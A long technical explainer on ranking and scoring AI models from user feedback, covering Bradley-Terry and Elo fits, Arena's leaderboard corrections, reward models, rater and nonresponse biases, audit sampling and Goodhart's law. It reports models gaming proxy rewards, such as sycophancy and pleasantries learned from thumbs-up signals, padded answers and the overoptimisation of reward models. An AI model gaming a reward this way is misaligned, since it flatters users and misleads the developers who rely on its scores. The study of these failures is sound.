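so a rating R is the strength θ multiplied by about 174, plus a constant. A gap of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. A gap of 10 points, which can separate several places near the top of a leaderboard, means 51.4%. Only the gaps have a meaning, because adding 500 to every rating would change none of the predictions. The score of 1500 that Arena's router Max earned says nothing without the scores of its rivals.

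Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same curve but can differ in how they find the ratings. Online Elo updates two ratings after each contest:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each rating change. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B's win then earns 17.5 points because B has the lower rating, so B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would finish ahead by the same margin, so the final ratings depend on the order of the wins.

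A joint fit avoids this by using all the votes at once. It looks for the strengths that make the whole record of choices most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \sigma(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})$$

In a joint fit, the order of the votes has no effect, so A and B come out equal. Online Elo gives old results less weight as new ones arrive, and a larger K reduces that weight faster. This suits chess players, who improve and age, better than a model version whose parameters stay fixed. A joint fit is less suitable if a provider quietly changes a model but keeps its name, because it averages the old and new behaviour.

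The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of ranking systems in which Elo rankings depended heavily on settings that the user chooses, such as K. Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Otherwise, it could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system from e-sports that tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results.

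### Arena's ranking method

Arena adopted Bradley-Terry in December 2023 and has since added several corrections. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before it appears on the leaderboard. The site usually picks public models for contests with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often. If a model's votes come from anonymous testing before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

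Arena filters votes before computing scores. It limits the number of votes it keeps for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which a user tries to identify the model, for example by asking its name, which account for under 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

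The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for things other than the models' strength. LMSYS (2024), the research group in which Arena began, introduced terms for the length of an answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the probability that i beats j becomes

$$\sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \beta\,(z_i - z_j)\big)$$

where z is a feature such as length and the fit estimates β from the votes. If users tend to choose longer answers, β is positive and explains part of a wordy model's wins, so its strength θ is lower than it would otherwise be. This correction removes too much if the longer answers really were more useful. In August 2025 Arena chose ordinary Bradley-Terry as the default for its search leaderboard because style seemed to work differently there.

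In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to estimate two effects and keep them out of the models' scores. It had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through, and found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if it came from the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

Arena also reweights the contests in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that a model that has been on the site for a year doesn't dominate the fit. The company claims that this keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting matters because the assumption that odds multiply holds only approximately, so the fitted score depends on which opponents count most. If the assumption held exactly, the unweighted votes would already give the right strengths on average. When every pair has equal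 weight, the ranking follows each model's average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Reweighting adds no information about a model with few votes, and Arena notes that it widens the confidence intervals.

Until July 2025, Arena computed those intervals by resampling the votes many times and repeating the fit each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. In December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released the code as a free package named Arena-Rank, so outsiders can rerun the ranking on the votes it publishes.

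Each model gets a raw rank, which is its position when models are ordered by score, and a rank spread. Arena defines the best rank in the spread as one plus the number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. For example, if A scores 1500 ± 6, B 1492 ± 5 and C 1480 ± 4, the intervals of A and B overlap, so each has a spread of 1 to 2. Arena treats them as tied, but a buyer who reads only the raw ranks would think A had beaten B. C's interval lies below both, so C is third with no spread.

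The intervals account for chance variation in the votes, but not for errors in the statistical model used to compute them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that retiring AI models makes the rankings less reliable. A joint fit compares an old model with a new one through shared opponents. When those opponents are retired, the comparison depends on longer chains of contests, often from periods when users were asking different things.

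### Scoring outputs that nobody has rated

Approval rates and Bradley-Terry strengths summarise existing votes, while a reward model predicts the ratings of new outputs. A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer changed so that it takes a conversation x and a response y and produces a single number instead of predicting the next word.

If the feedback is a yes-or-no signal, such as a thumbs-up, σ turns that number into a probability p that the signal will occur. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss small:

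$$L = -\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here s is 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 when the user approves and 2.30 when she doesn't. If 90% of users approve of a certain kind of answer, predicting 0.9 every time gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.47 for predicting 0.99 and 0.44 for predicting 0.7. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true approval rate.

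A model's predicted probabilities reflect how common a signal is in its training data. Meta's heart predictor was trained on a sample in which a tenth of the messages had hearts, compared with one in a thousand in real use. Including more hearts helps the model learn to recognize a rare signal, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. After correcting for the difference, a raw prediction of 50% would mean a chance of about 0.9%. The correction doesn't change the order of the responses, so it matters for a published probability but not for a ranking.

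Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five signals from users of Meta's chat characters: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictors for continuing the conversation and for a thumbs-up were reliable enough to select training examples.

For side-by-side choices, the reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same conversation. If a rater chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

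$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a strength for each response instead of each AI system. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

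The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same conversation, so adding 10 to the score of every response to questions about recipes wouldn't change it. A score of 2 for a recipe and 1 for legal advice therefore doesn't show that the recipe is better, and a developer can't turn such a score into a trust label without comparing it with checked outputs.

Nie and colleagues also trained a kind of preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. It can pick up details that matter only when comparing responses, but it can't score a response on its own. They used the model that scores single responses for training and both kinds for evaluation, since a chat model is less likely to have learned to exploit the errors of both. Before training, they filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis to keep the preference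 models from simply learning to prefer longer answers.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models systematically inflate the scores of responses from certain AI models, and used Arena's Elo scores to calibrate the reward models. Arena found in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

Arena has nevertheless used predictions for rankings since 30 July 2026, when it launched AutoEval. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes reward models trained on millions of users' choices, and Arena (2026) says they can rank a new model in hours instead of days. The ratings are provisional while human votes accumulate. They are most likely to be wrong for a model that writes in a way earlier voters never saw, but an early ranking would also be most interesting for such a model.

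A small set of human ratings can correct the bias in a large set of predictions. *AutoEval Done Right* develops methods of this kind, and the simplest version is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean prediction on all outputs} + \text{mean of (rating} - \text{prediction) on rated outputs}$$

Suppose a reward model predicts 80% approval across 100,000 outputs. People also rated 400 of those outputs and approved of 75%, while the model had predicted 82%. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 73%. The predictions reduce the effect of luck in the small sample, and the ratings remove the model's average bias. This works if the 400 outputs are a random sample. If users chose which outputs to rate, the correction also includes the effect of any differences between those users and the rest.

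### Combining several signals

A developer with several signals can combine them in a weighted sum, or set a minimum for some and maximise the rest. The signals in a weighted sum first need a common scale. Suppose version A has an approval rate of 0.82 and one heart per thousand messages, while version B has 0.80 and 1.4 hearts per thousand. Adding the two rates with equal weights gives 0.821 for A and 0.8014 for B. A scores higher because hearts are so rare that they barely affect the sum, even with equal weight.

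The usual fix is to divide each signal by its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between versions. If the standard deviation is 0.04 for approval and 0.2 per thousand for hearts, A leads by half a unit on approval and B leads by two units on hearts, so B wins. But these units depend on which versions are compared. Adding a failed version that got almost no hearts might raise the standard deviation for hearts to one per thousand. B's lead on hearts would then shrink to 0.4 units and A would win, although neither version had changed. Calculating the standard deviations in advance from a stable set of past versions is safer.

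Arena (2026), in *Factuality in the Arena*, combines human votes with checks of factual accuracy. A program extracts the claims that it can check on the web from each response, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena averages these probabilities for each side and turns the gap into a kind of vote:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{T}\right)$$

If A's claims average 0.92 and B's 0.85, then T = 1 would give A 52% of a win, and the accuracy check would hardly affect the ranking. With T = 0.05, A would get 80%. Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. It then finds the strengths that minimise

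$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme strengths. Both losses are Bradley-Terry losses, and w is 25% by default. If only one response contains checkable claims, it ties when they are true on the whole and loses when they are false, so a model isn't penalised for making no claims. The ranking drew on about 130,000 contests in text chat, and the two signals had only a weak positive correlation.

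Arena expects that models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", but a 25% weight on accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If the combined rating behaves roughly like a weighted average, a model that leads a rival by 40 points on preference and trails it by 100 on accuracy still ranks 5 points ahead.

Arena's agent leaderboard scores models by combining several signals, without pairwise votes. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, measures how the model differs from the average across models on each signal, and then averages the results. The leaderboard started in June 2026 with five signals: whether users marked a task as a success, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent fixed mistakes when users corrected it, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

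Even on a common scale, two of these signals gave no credit for error-free work. The score for fixing mistakes counted only turns after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. The score for failed commands covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Arena changed both in the autumn of 2026 so that error-free work counts in a model's favour, and published further updates to its signals in November.

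If the developer instead sets a minimum τ for the trust score, the task is to find

$$\max V \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \ge \tau$$

T is the trust score and V is the value score. They can use different scales, but a given trust score must always mean the same thing, so a reward model trained only on preferences can't supply it. The developer should require the lower confidence bound of the trust score to meet the minimum, because a version can pass a small test by luck. If at least 99.9% of a version's claims about its own actions must be true, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 randomly chosen claims with no errors.

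During training, a developer can enforce a minimum trust score with a penalty that grows while the score is below the minimum and shrinks once the score is above it. The resulting objective has the form of a weighted sum, with the weight determined by the minimum.

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Votes on each output | There are enough votes for luck to even out |
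| Bayesian average | Votes and a prior | Votes are independent and the prior is reasonable |
| Lower confidence bound | Votes, a prior and a confidence level | Votes are independent, and a wrongly high score is worse than a wrongly low one |
| Decayed average | Votes in order of arrival | The decay matches the pace of real change |
| Online Elo | Pairwise choices in order of arrival | Strengths drift at a pace that suits K |
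| Joint Bradley-Terry fit | All pairwise choices, with shared opponents | Odds multiply and strengths stay fixed |
| Bradley-Terry with style terms | Pairwise choices and features of each answer | A feature has the same effect for every model |
| Predictor of a yes-or-no signal | Many outputs, each with or without the signal | New outputs and users resemble past ones |
| Preference reward model | Pairs of responses to the same request, with a choice | Past raters' preferences hold for new responses |
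| Predictions with a human correction | Many predictions and a few human ratings | The rated outputs are a random sample |
| Weighted sum | Several scores on a common scale, and weights | A gain on one score makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate |
| Minimum on one score | A score with a fixed meaning, and a threshold | Nothing else makes up for falling below the threshold |

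## Errors in measuring quality from user feedback

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the votes, but not for nonresponse bias, which occurs when the users who vote differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users vote, the assistant gets 8 thumbs-ups. If 5% of the 200 dissatisfied users vote, the assistant gets 10 thumbs-downs. Its approval rate is then 8 out of 18, or 44%, although 80% of its users are satisfied.

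Collecting more votes doesn't correct this error. With a million users and the same voting rates, the developer would have 18,000 votes and an approval rate of 44.4%, with a 95% confidence interval extending less than one percentage point either way. The true figure would be about 35 points above the top of that interval.

The size of the error depends on how much more often dissatisfied users vote. If they are k times as likely to vote as satisfied users, then

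$$\text{observed odds of approval} = \frac{\text{true odds of approval}}{k}$$

In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and k is 5, so the observed odds are 4 to 5. If satisfied users voted five times as often instead, the observed odds would be 20 to 1, and the observed approval rate would be 95%.

A comparison between two versions can still be correct if k is the same for both. A version that satisfies 85% of users would have an approval rate of 53%, so it would correctly rank above the first version, although the gap would appear to be nine points instead of five. But k can change without any change in quality. If a new button design doubled the share of satisfied users who vote, the first version would get 16 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, and its approval rate would rise from 44% to 62%. An A/B test doesn't prevent this error if the new version itself affects who votes, for instance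 by ending its answers with "Did this help?" Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but the people who vote in each group may still differ.

### Reweighting the votes

A developer can partly correct for differences in who votes by giving more weight to votes from groups that rarely vote. Say an assistant has 8,000 casual users, of whom 90% are satisfied and 1% vote, and 2,000 programmers, of whom 60% are satisfied and 6% vote. The casual users cast 80 votes and the programmers cast 120, with 72 positive votes from each group. The raw approval rate is 144 of 200, or 72%. If each casual user's vote counts for 100 people and each programmer's for about 17, the rate becomes 84%, which is the true share of satisfied users.

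Reweighting works here because satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group were equally likely to vote. It would not correct the score for the thousand users in the first example, where dissatisfaction itself made people vote. If the developer split them into phone users and laptop users, and the same thing happened in both groups, each group would have an approval rate of 44%, and so would any weighted average of the two. Reweighting can also make a score very unstable. If only two of the 8,000 casual users had voted, each vote would stand for 4,000 people, and the score would move by 40 points if one of the two voters changed their mind.

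Without assumptions about the users who stay silent, the 18 votes in the first example are compatible with anything from 0.8% to 99% of the thousand users being satisfied. Asking 100 randomly chosen users directly is much more informative. If 60 answer and 51 of those are satisfied, then between 51% and 91% of the hundred are satisfied, whatever the other 40 think. That range is still wide, but it doesn't depend on guessing why people vote.

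### Votes in live conversations

Users may vote on a reply because of something other than its quality. Nie and colleagues found four such biases when they trained models to predict how users would react to Meta's chat characters.

Delayed feedback is one source of error. Users often skip the thumbs-up when an AI character asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. For example, if a woman asks for a hotel and the assistant asks about her budget, the question may make the recommendation good, but the recommendation gets the vote. The predictors of thumbs-ups therefore scored long-winded replies higher than clarifying questions.

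Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A predictor trained on this feedback can therefore learn to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. It may also be why Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, began saying "bye" almost four times as often.

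The ratio of positive to negative votes also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and generating images. Suppose role-play replies get 19 thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, while images get 3. A predictor that scored every role-play reply at 0.95 and every image at 0.75 would be right on average for both, but its scores wouldn't separate good outputs from bad ones within either use. A developer who used it to compare the two features would mostly be measuring how readily each feature's users give a thumbs-up.

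The last bias is spillover from earlier turns. The predictors relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. A developer can test for this by replacing only the final reply with a poor one. If the predicted score barely falls, the predictor is relying mainly on the earlier messages.

The votes are still useful despite these biases. In a small study, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and found that the predictions correlated highly with the scores of their main reward model, which they had trained on annotators' choices. The two kinds of model also gave similar results when comparing versions of the chatbot. The similar results are plausible because comparing versions on the same prompts keeps the kind of use and the earlier messages the same. The biases toward farewells and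 against clarifying questions remain, because they come from the replies themselves. Agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with a careful check of quality, because both models could have the same bias.

Paid annotation didn't fully solve the problem. The main reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When the team searched for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Picking prompts whose replies varied widely in score worked better. The reward model also scored English replies higher when users wrote in Hindi, and the team had to collect extra comparisons to correct this.

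Signals based on users' or agents' behaviour have errors of a different kind, because a program has to decide what each action means. Arena used simple rules to detect when an AI agent's command had failed. The rules counted some correct tests and empty search results as failures, and missed some errors inside chains of commands. In October 2026 the company replaced the rules with a language model that assesses each command based on its purpose and outcome. The model is probably more accurate, but the score now depends on its judgement.

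### Disagreement between raters

Even careful raters often disagree about which of two replies is better. To find out how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample from real traffic. They trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs all three annotators agreed on, all the labels, including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous labels.

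| Training labels | Model scoring one reply: random test labels | Same model: unanimous test labels | Model comparing two replies: random test labels | Same model: unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All, including contradictions | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

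The percentages show how often the reward model picked the same reply as the label. On the unanimous labels, training improved the models by about four to six points. On the random labels, the same improvement nearly disappeared, so a developer who tested only on those might have concluded that training had failed.

Some arithmetic explains why. If three annotators must choose between two replies and don't all agree, they split two to one. A label picked at random from such a pair matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so even a model that always agreed with the majority would score 67%. If a model agrees with the majority on a share a of these pairs, its expected score is

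$$\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}a$$

A three-point improvement in *a* therefore raises the score by only one point. Detecting a difference one-third as large takes about nine times as many comparisons.

Noisy labels did much less harm in training. A model trained on one random label per pair did about as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs, probably because many of the annotators' errors cancelled out. Nie and colleagues caution that they measured how engaging a reply was, which is subjective, and that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three annotators can all miss that an answer about cooked rice leaves out the danger of keeping it warm.

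User votes are harder to check this way because each output in a private chat normally has only one reader, so the developer can't ask other users whether they agree. The developer can show the conversation to annotators, but they don't know what the user wanted beyond what she typed.

Changes over time also cause errors. One of Meta's reward models fell to chance accuracy within a month, and others did little better. The team tested three successive reward models on later batches of comparisons from live chats, and accuracy across the six tests ranged from 50.0% to 54.6%. On stored conversations it ranged from 55.5% to 61.9%. Disagreement between annotators can't fully explain these results, because a reward model whose training included the December 2024 batch reached 66.9% on the live comparisons from that batch, which shows that the labels contained a pattern to learn. The team attributes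 the difference to the way live conversations change from turn to turn. A developer who used last month's reward model to score a new version's live chats would get scores barely more accurate than chance.

### What raters overlook

Raters can only penalise faults they notice. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well human ratings, which researchers then widely treated as the standard for judging language models, reflected specific errors. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten types of error, while another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

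Refusing a reasonable request lowered the crowdworkers' quality ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less. This is unsurprising, because refusals are obvious, whereas finding a factual error takes knowledge or effort. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another most about refusals and least about factual errors.

Having crowdworkers check for each error separately didn't remove the bias. Some texts in the experiment answered a different request from the one shown above them. These texts were irrelevant but no less true than the others. The crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts independently of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in these texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a text and that this affects how they judge everything else about it.

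In a second experiment, the researchers gave the AI models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked some of the texts themselves and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

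A text's perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with its rated quality. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers' own checks weren't fully independent, since they knew what they were testing. The models are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be the hardest to notice. These crowdworkers had instructions to look for errors, whereas a user giving a quick thumbs-up usually has no reason to check anything.

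### Length, formatting and speed

An answer's appearance can affect votes as much as its tone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the style correction that LMSYS introduced in August 2024. They measured the difference in length between answers A and B relative to their total length:

$$z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. This fits how people read, since few would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer. Length had the largest estimated effect on votes, and headings, bold text and lists had much smaller effects.

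The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models with high scores, below most of the leading models of the time, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Before the correction, a company choosing a model for its accuracy might have picked one that voters liked partly for its longer answers.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk of correcting too much, since step-by-step reasoning can make a model's answer both longer and more accurate. A randomised trial would avoid this by showing different voters different versions of the same answer, such as short and long or with and without formatting, and the team planned to run such trials. But even a perfect trial would only show how much formatting affects votes, not whether it should count as quality. A numbered list probably helps someone following a recipe,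 but bold text scattered through an essay may only make it look more thorough.

Rankings now correct for more features of an answer. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone, rated from very negative to very positive, after the site's staff noticed that newer models were more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time, since a user may choose an answer because it appeared sooner. Users benefit from speed, so a router should take it into account, but a company that plans to run the model on faster hardware needs a ranking that leaves it out.

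A correction can only cover a feature that somebody thought to measure. Arena had corrected for length for well over a year before it found the advantages of the left-hand answer and of models from the same maker. Some votes shouldn't have counted at all. In September 2025 Arena discovered that people were asking for new pictures in contests between models that could read images but couldn't produce them there. Neither answer could satisfy the request, so the vote showed little about how well either model read images. Arena now filters out such requests.

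### Feedback that AI judges miss

In a September 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, users' complaints contained information that a strong AI judge, a language model that compares answers, often missed. This is evidence against replacing user feedback with an AI judge, even if users overlook errors and respond to style.

The researchers planted errors in good answers so that they would know for certain what was wrong with each one. They started with OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. Another model then damaged each answer in four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping one name or number for another, and inverting a logical condition. For example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became one to delete every account. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B,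 then tried to improve the damaged answers, once with a simulated user complaint and once without.

The larger model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, a smaller gain than with the real complaints described earlier. The simulated complaints explained how to fix the error, so it isn't surprising that they helped. Making them vaguer produced a more interesting result.

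| What the simulated user wrote | Extra errors the larger model fixed | Extra errors the smaller model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 points | 32 points |
| What the error was, without the fix | 6 points | 17 points |
| Only that something was wrong | 3 points | 10 points |

The word "wrong" alone contains about as much information as a thumbs-down, but it still helped a little. Most of the benefit came from more detailed feedback, which users rarely provide.

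The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revised answers without seeing the complaint. On the real cases, it preferred the revision made without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the larger model. That preference could have been right, since both revisions might have fixed the problem and the one made without feedback might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

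| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem | Number | Judge preferred the corrected answer | Judge preferred the uncorrected answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

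The 62.8% is the most striking figure but one of the least reliable. An automated check decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real cases it agreed only weakly with a human checker (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The same check selected the cases for the comparison, so some of the supposedly uncorrected answers may have been fine, and the judge may have been right to prefer them. For planted errors, kappa was 0.81, so there is much better evidence that the judge chose a faulty answer over a corrected one in 39.0% of those cases.

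Style seems to be part of the reason. The judge chose the original answer over an almost identical damaged copy at least 96% of the time, but it did much worse once a model had rewritten both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed tone and formatting more often and content less often. But the 205 cases are also harder than average, because they include only errors that the larger model couldn't fix without help.

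The judge may also miss the same errors as the model whose work it is judging. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two revisions by the smaller model, only one of which fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only with feedback. A user who runs the code and sees it fail can report the second kind of error even without knowing the cause.

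This matters for the dispute over whether user feedback is too noisy to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that answers regenerated from scratch beat answers that used the feedback, but it used a reward model to compare them. If reward models share the judge's weakness, the feedback may have been more useful than that comparison suggested. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model on the feedback to test this.

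### Correcting a score with an audit sample

Users and AI judges make different mistakes, so a developer needs a way to check both. The most direct way is an audit sample, a random set of outputs that experts check slowly against a stated standard. The developer can then use the audit to correct a score that covers all outputs, using the earlier formula for correcting predictions. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

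Suppose a reward model predicts an average quality of 0.90 over all of a version's outputs. Experts audit 200 of them, chosen at random. The reward model's average prediction for these 200 is 0.91, but the experts pass only 78%. The predictions are therefore 0.13 too high on average, and the corrected estimate is

$$0.90 + (0.78 - 0.91) = 0.77$$

The estimate is slightly below the experts' pass rate of 0.78 because the audited outputs seem to have been slightly better than average. With the experts' verdicts alone, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.06. If the predictions account for half of the variation in those verdicts, the interval shrinks to about ±0.04, which would take 400 audits using the verdicts alone.

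Poor predictions can make the estimate worse, because they add noise without adding information. The developer can limit this by using only part of the adjustment:

$$\text{estimate} = 0.78 + \lambda\,(0.90 - 0.91)$$

With λ = 1 this gives 0.77 as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The audited outputs show which value of λ is best. If the predictions are unrelated to the experts' verdicts, λ should be 0.

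The random sample has to cover all the outputs the score describes. An audit limited to users who allow the company to read their conversations could make the version look better or worse than it is. The sample also has to be recent, because reward models go out of date and a correction of 0.13 from September might be wrong in October.

An average correction can hide large differences between kinds of request. The reward model might be almost right about recipes and far too generous about legal advice, and if only ten of 200 audits cover legal answers, the developer can't learn much about that error. A router that scores each kind of request separately needs enough audits of each kind. For example, the developer can audit one in 50 medical answers and one in 5,000 of the rest, as long as it gives each medical result a hundredth of the weight of any other result when calculating the overall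 score. Rare failures are still difficult to measure. If one output in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random audit of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of finding none.

The correction also treats the auditors as reliable. Say they pass 98% of good outputs but also wrongly pass 30% of bad ones, perhaps because the bad ones sound confident. If q is the true share of good outputs, then

$$0.98\,q + 0.30\,(1-q) = 0.77$$

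which gives q = 0.69. The corrected score of 0.77 would still be eight points too high, and auditing more outputs with the same auditors wouldn't change that. To estimate how often auditors miss errors, a developer can plant some, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, and count how many the auditors find. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so this gives only a rough idea.

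Using an AI judge as the auditor would make the audit much cheaper, but the judge could miss the same faults as the reward model. Their scores would then agree, and the correction would be close to zero however bad the outputs were. Human experts can also miss faults, because they may not know what the user was trying to do and can't see harms that appear only later. Showing them the user's follow-up messages would help, since complaints often point to faults that a reader would miss. But a complaint can also make a good answer look bad, so it seems best to have the experts judge each output before reading the follow-up and again afterwards.

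## What happens when a system is optimised for its score

An audit measures a score's error on a model's current outputs. If the developer trains the model to raise that score, the outputs change and a correction based on the audit may no longer apply. The error also tends to grow, because training favours whatever the score overrates.

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who published the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites Marilyn Strathern for the usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". More exactly, suppose a developer uses a proxy U, such as a predicted thumbs-up, to stand for quality V. In the outputs the developer has checked, a higher U goes with a higher V. When the developer selects or trains for high U, V rises by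 less than that relationship predicts, and may level off or fall. Overoptimisation means pushing U so far that V levels off or falls.

### Noise, range and cause

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several causes of overoptimization, using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. One is noise in the score. A reply can get a high score because it is good or because noise raised its score, so choosing the highest-scoring reply favours both quality and noise.

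Training can also push a model's answers outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. If raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and mostly preferred the longer ones, a reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. Training can then produce 2,000-word answers, a length nobody rated and few people want. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

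The proxy may also depend on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long because they contain more, but padding a thin answer to the same length adds no information, even when that length is within the range that raters saw.

### Choosing the best of 16

In a simple case, each reply's score is U = V + X, where V is its value and X is random error (noise). V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 16 standard normal numbers is 1.77 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score among 16 replies is about 2.5 on average.

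Its expected value is only half of that. In general,

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

and here the two variances are equal, so a score of 2.5 means an expected value of 1.25.

| Replies to choose from | Score of the top scorer | Its expected value | Value if the developer could choose by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
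| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection still helps here, and choosing from more outputs helps more, but a developer who reads the score as the value overstates the gain by a factor of two. A noisier score makes the overstatement worse. If the error had twice the standard deviation, the best of 16 would score 3.95 but have a value of 0.79, so the top score would be higher even though the selected output was less valuable.

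Value keeps rising with the score under this kind of noise, so the noise can't explain cases where more optimisation makes a model worse. Those cases must come from a different kind of error or from one of the other two causes.

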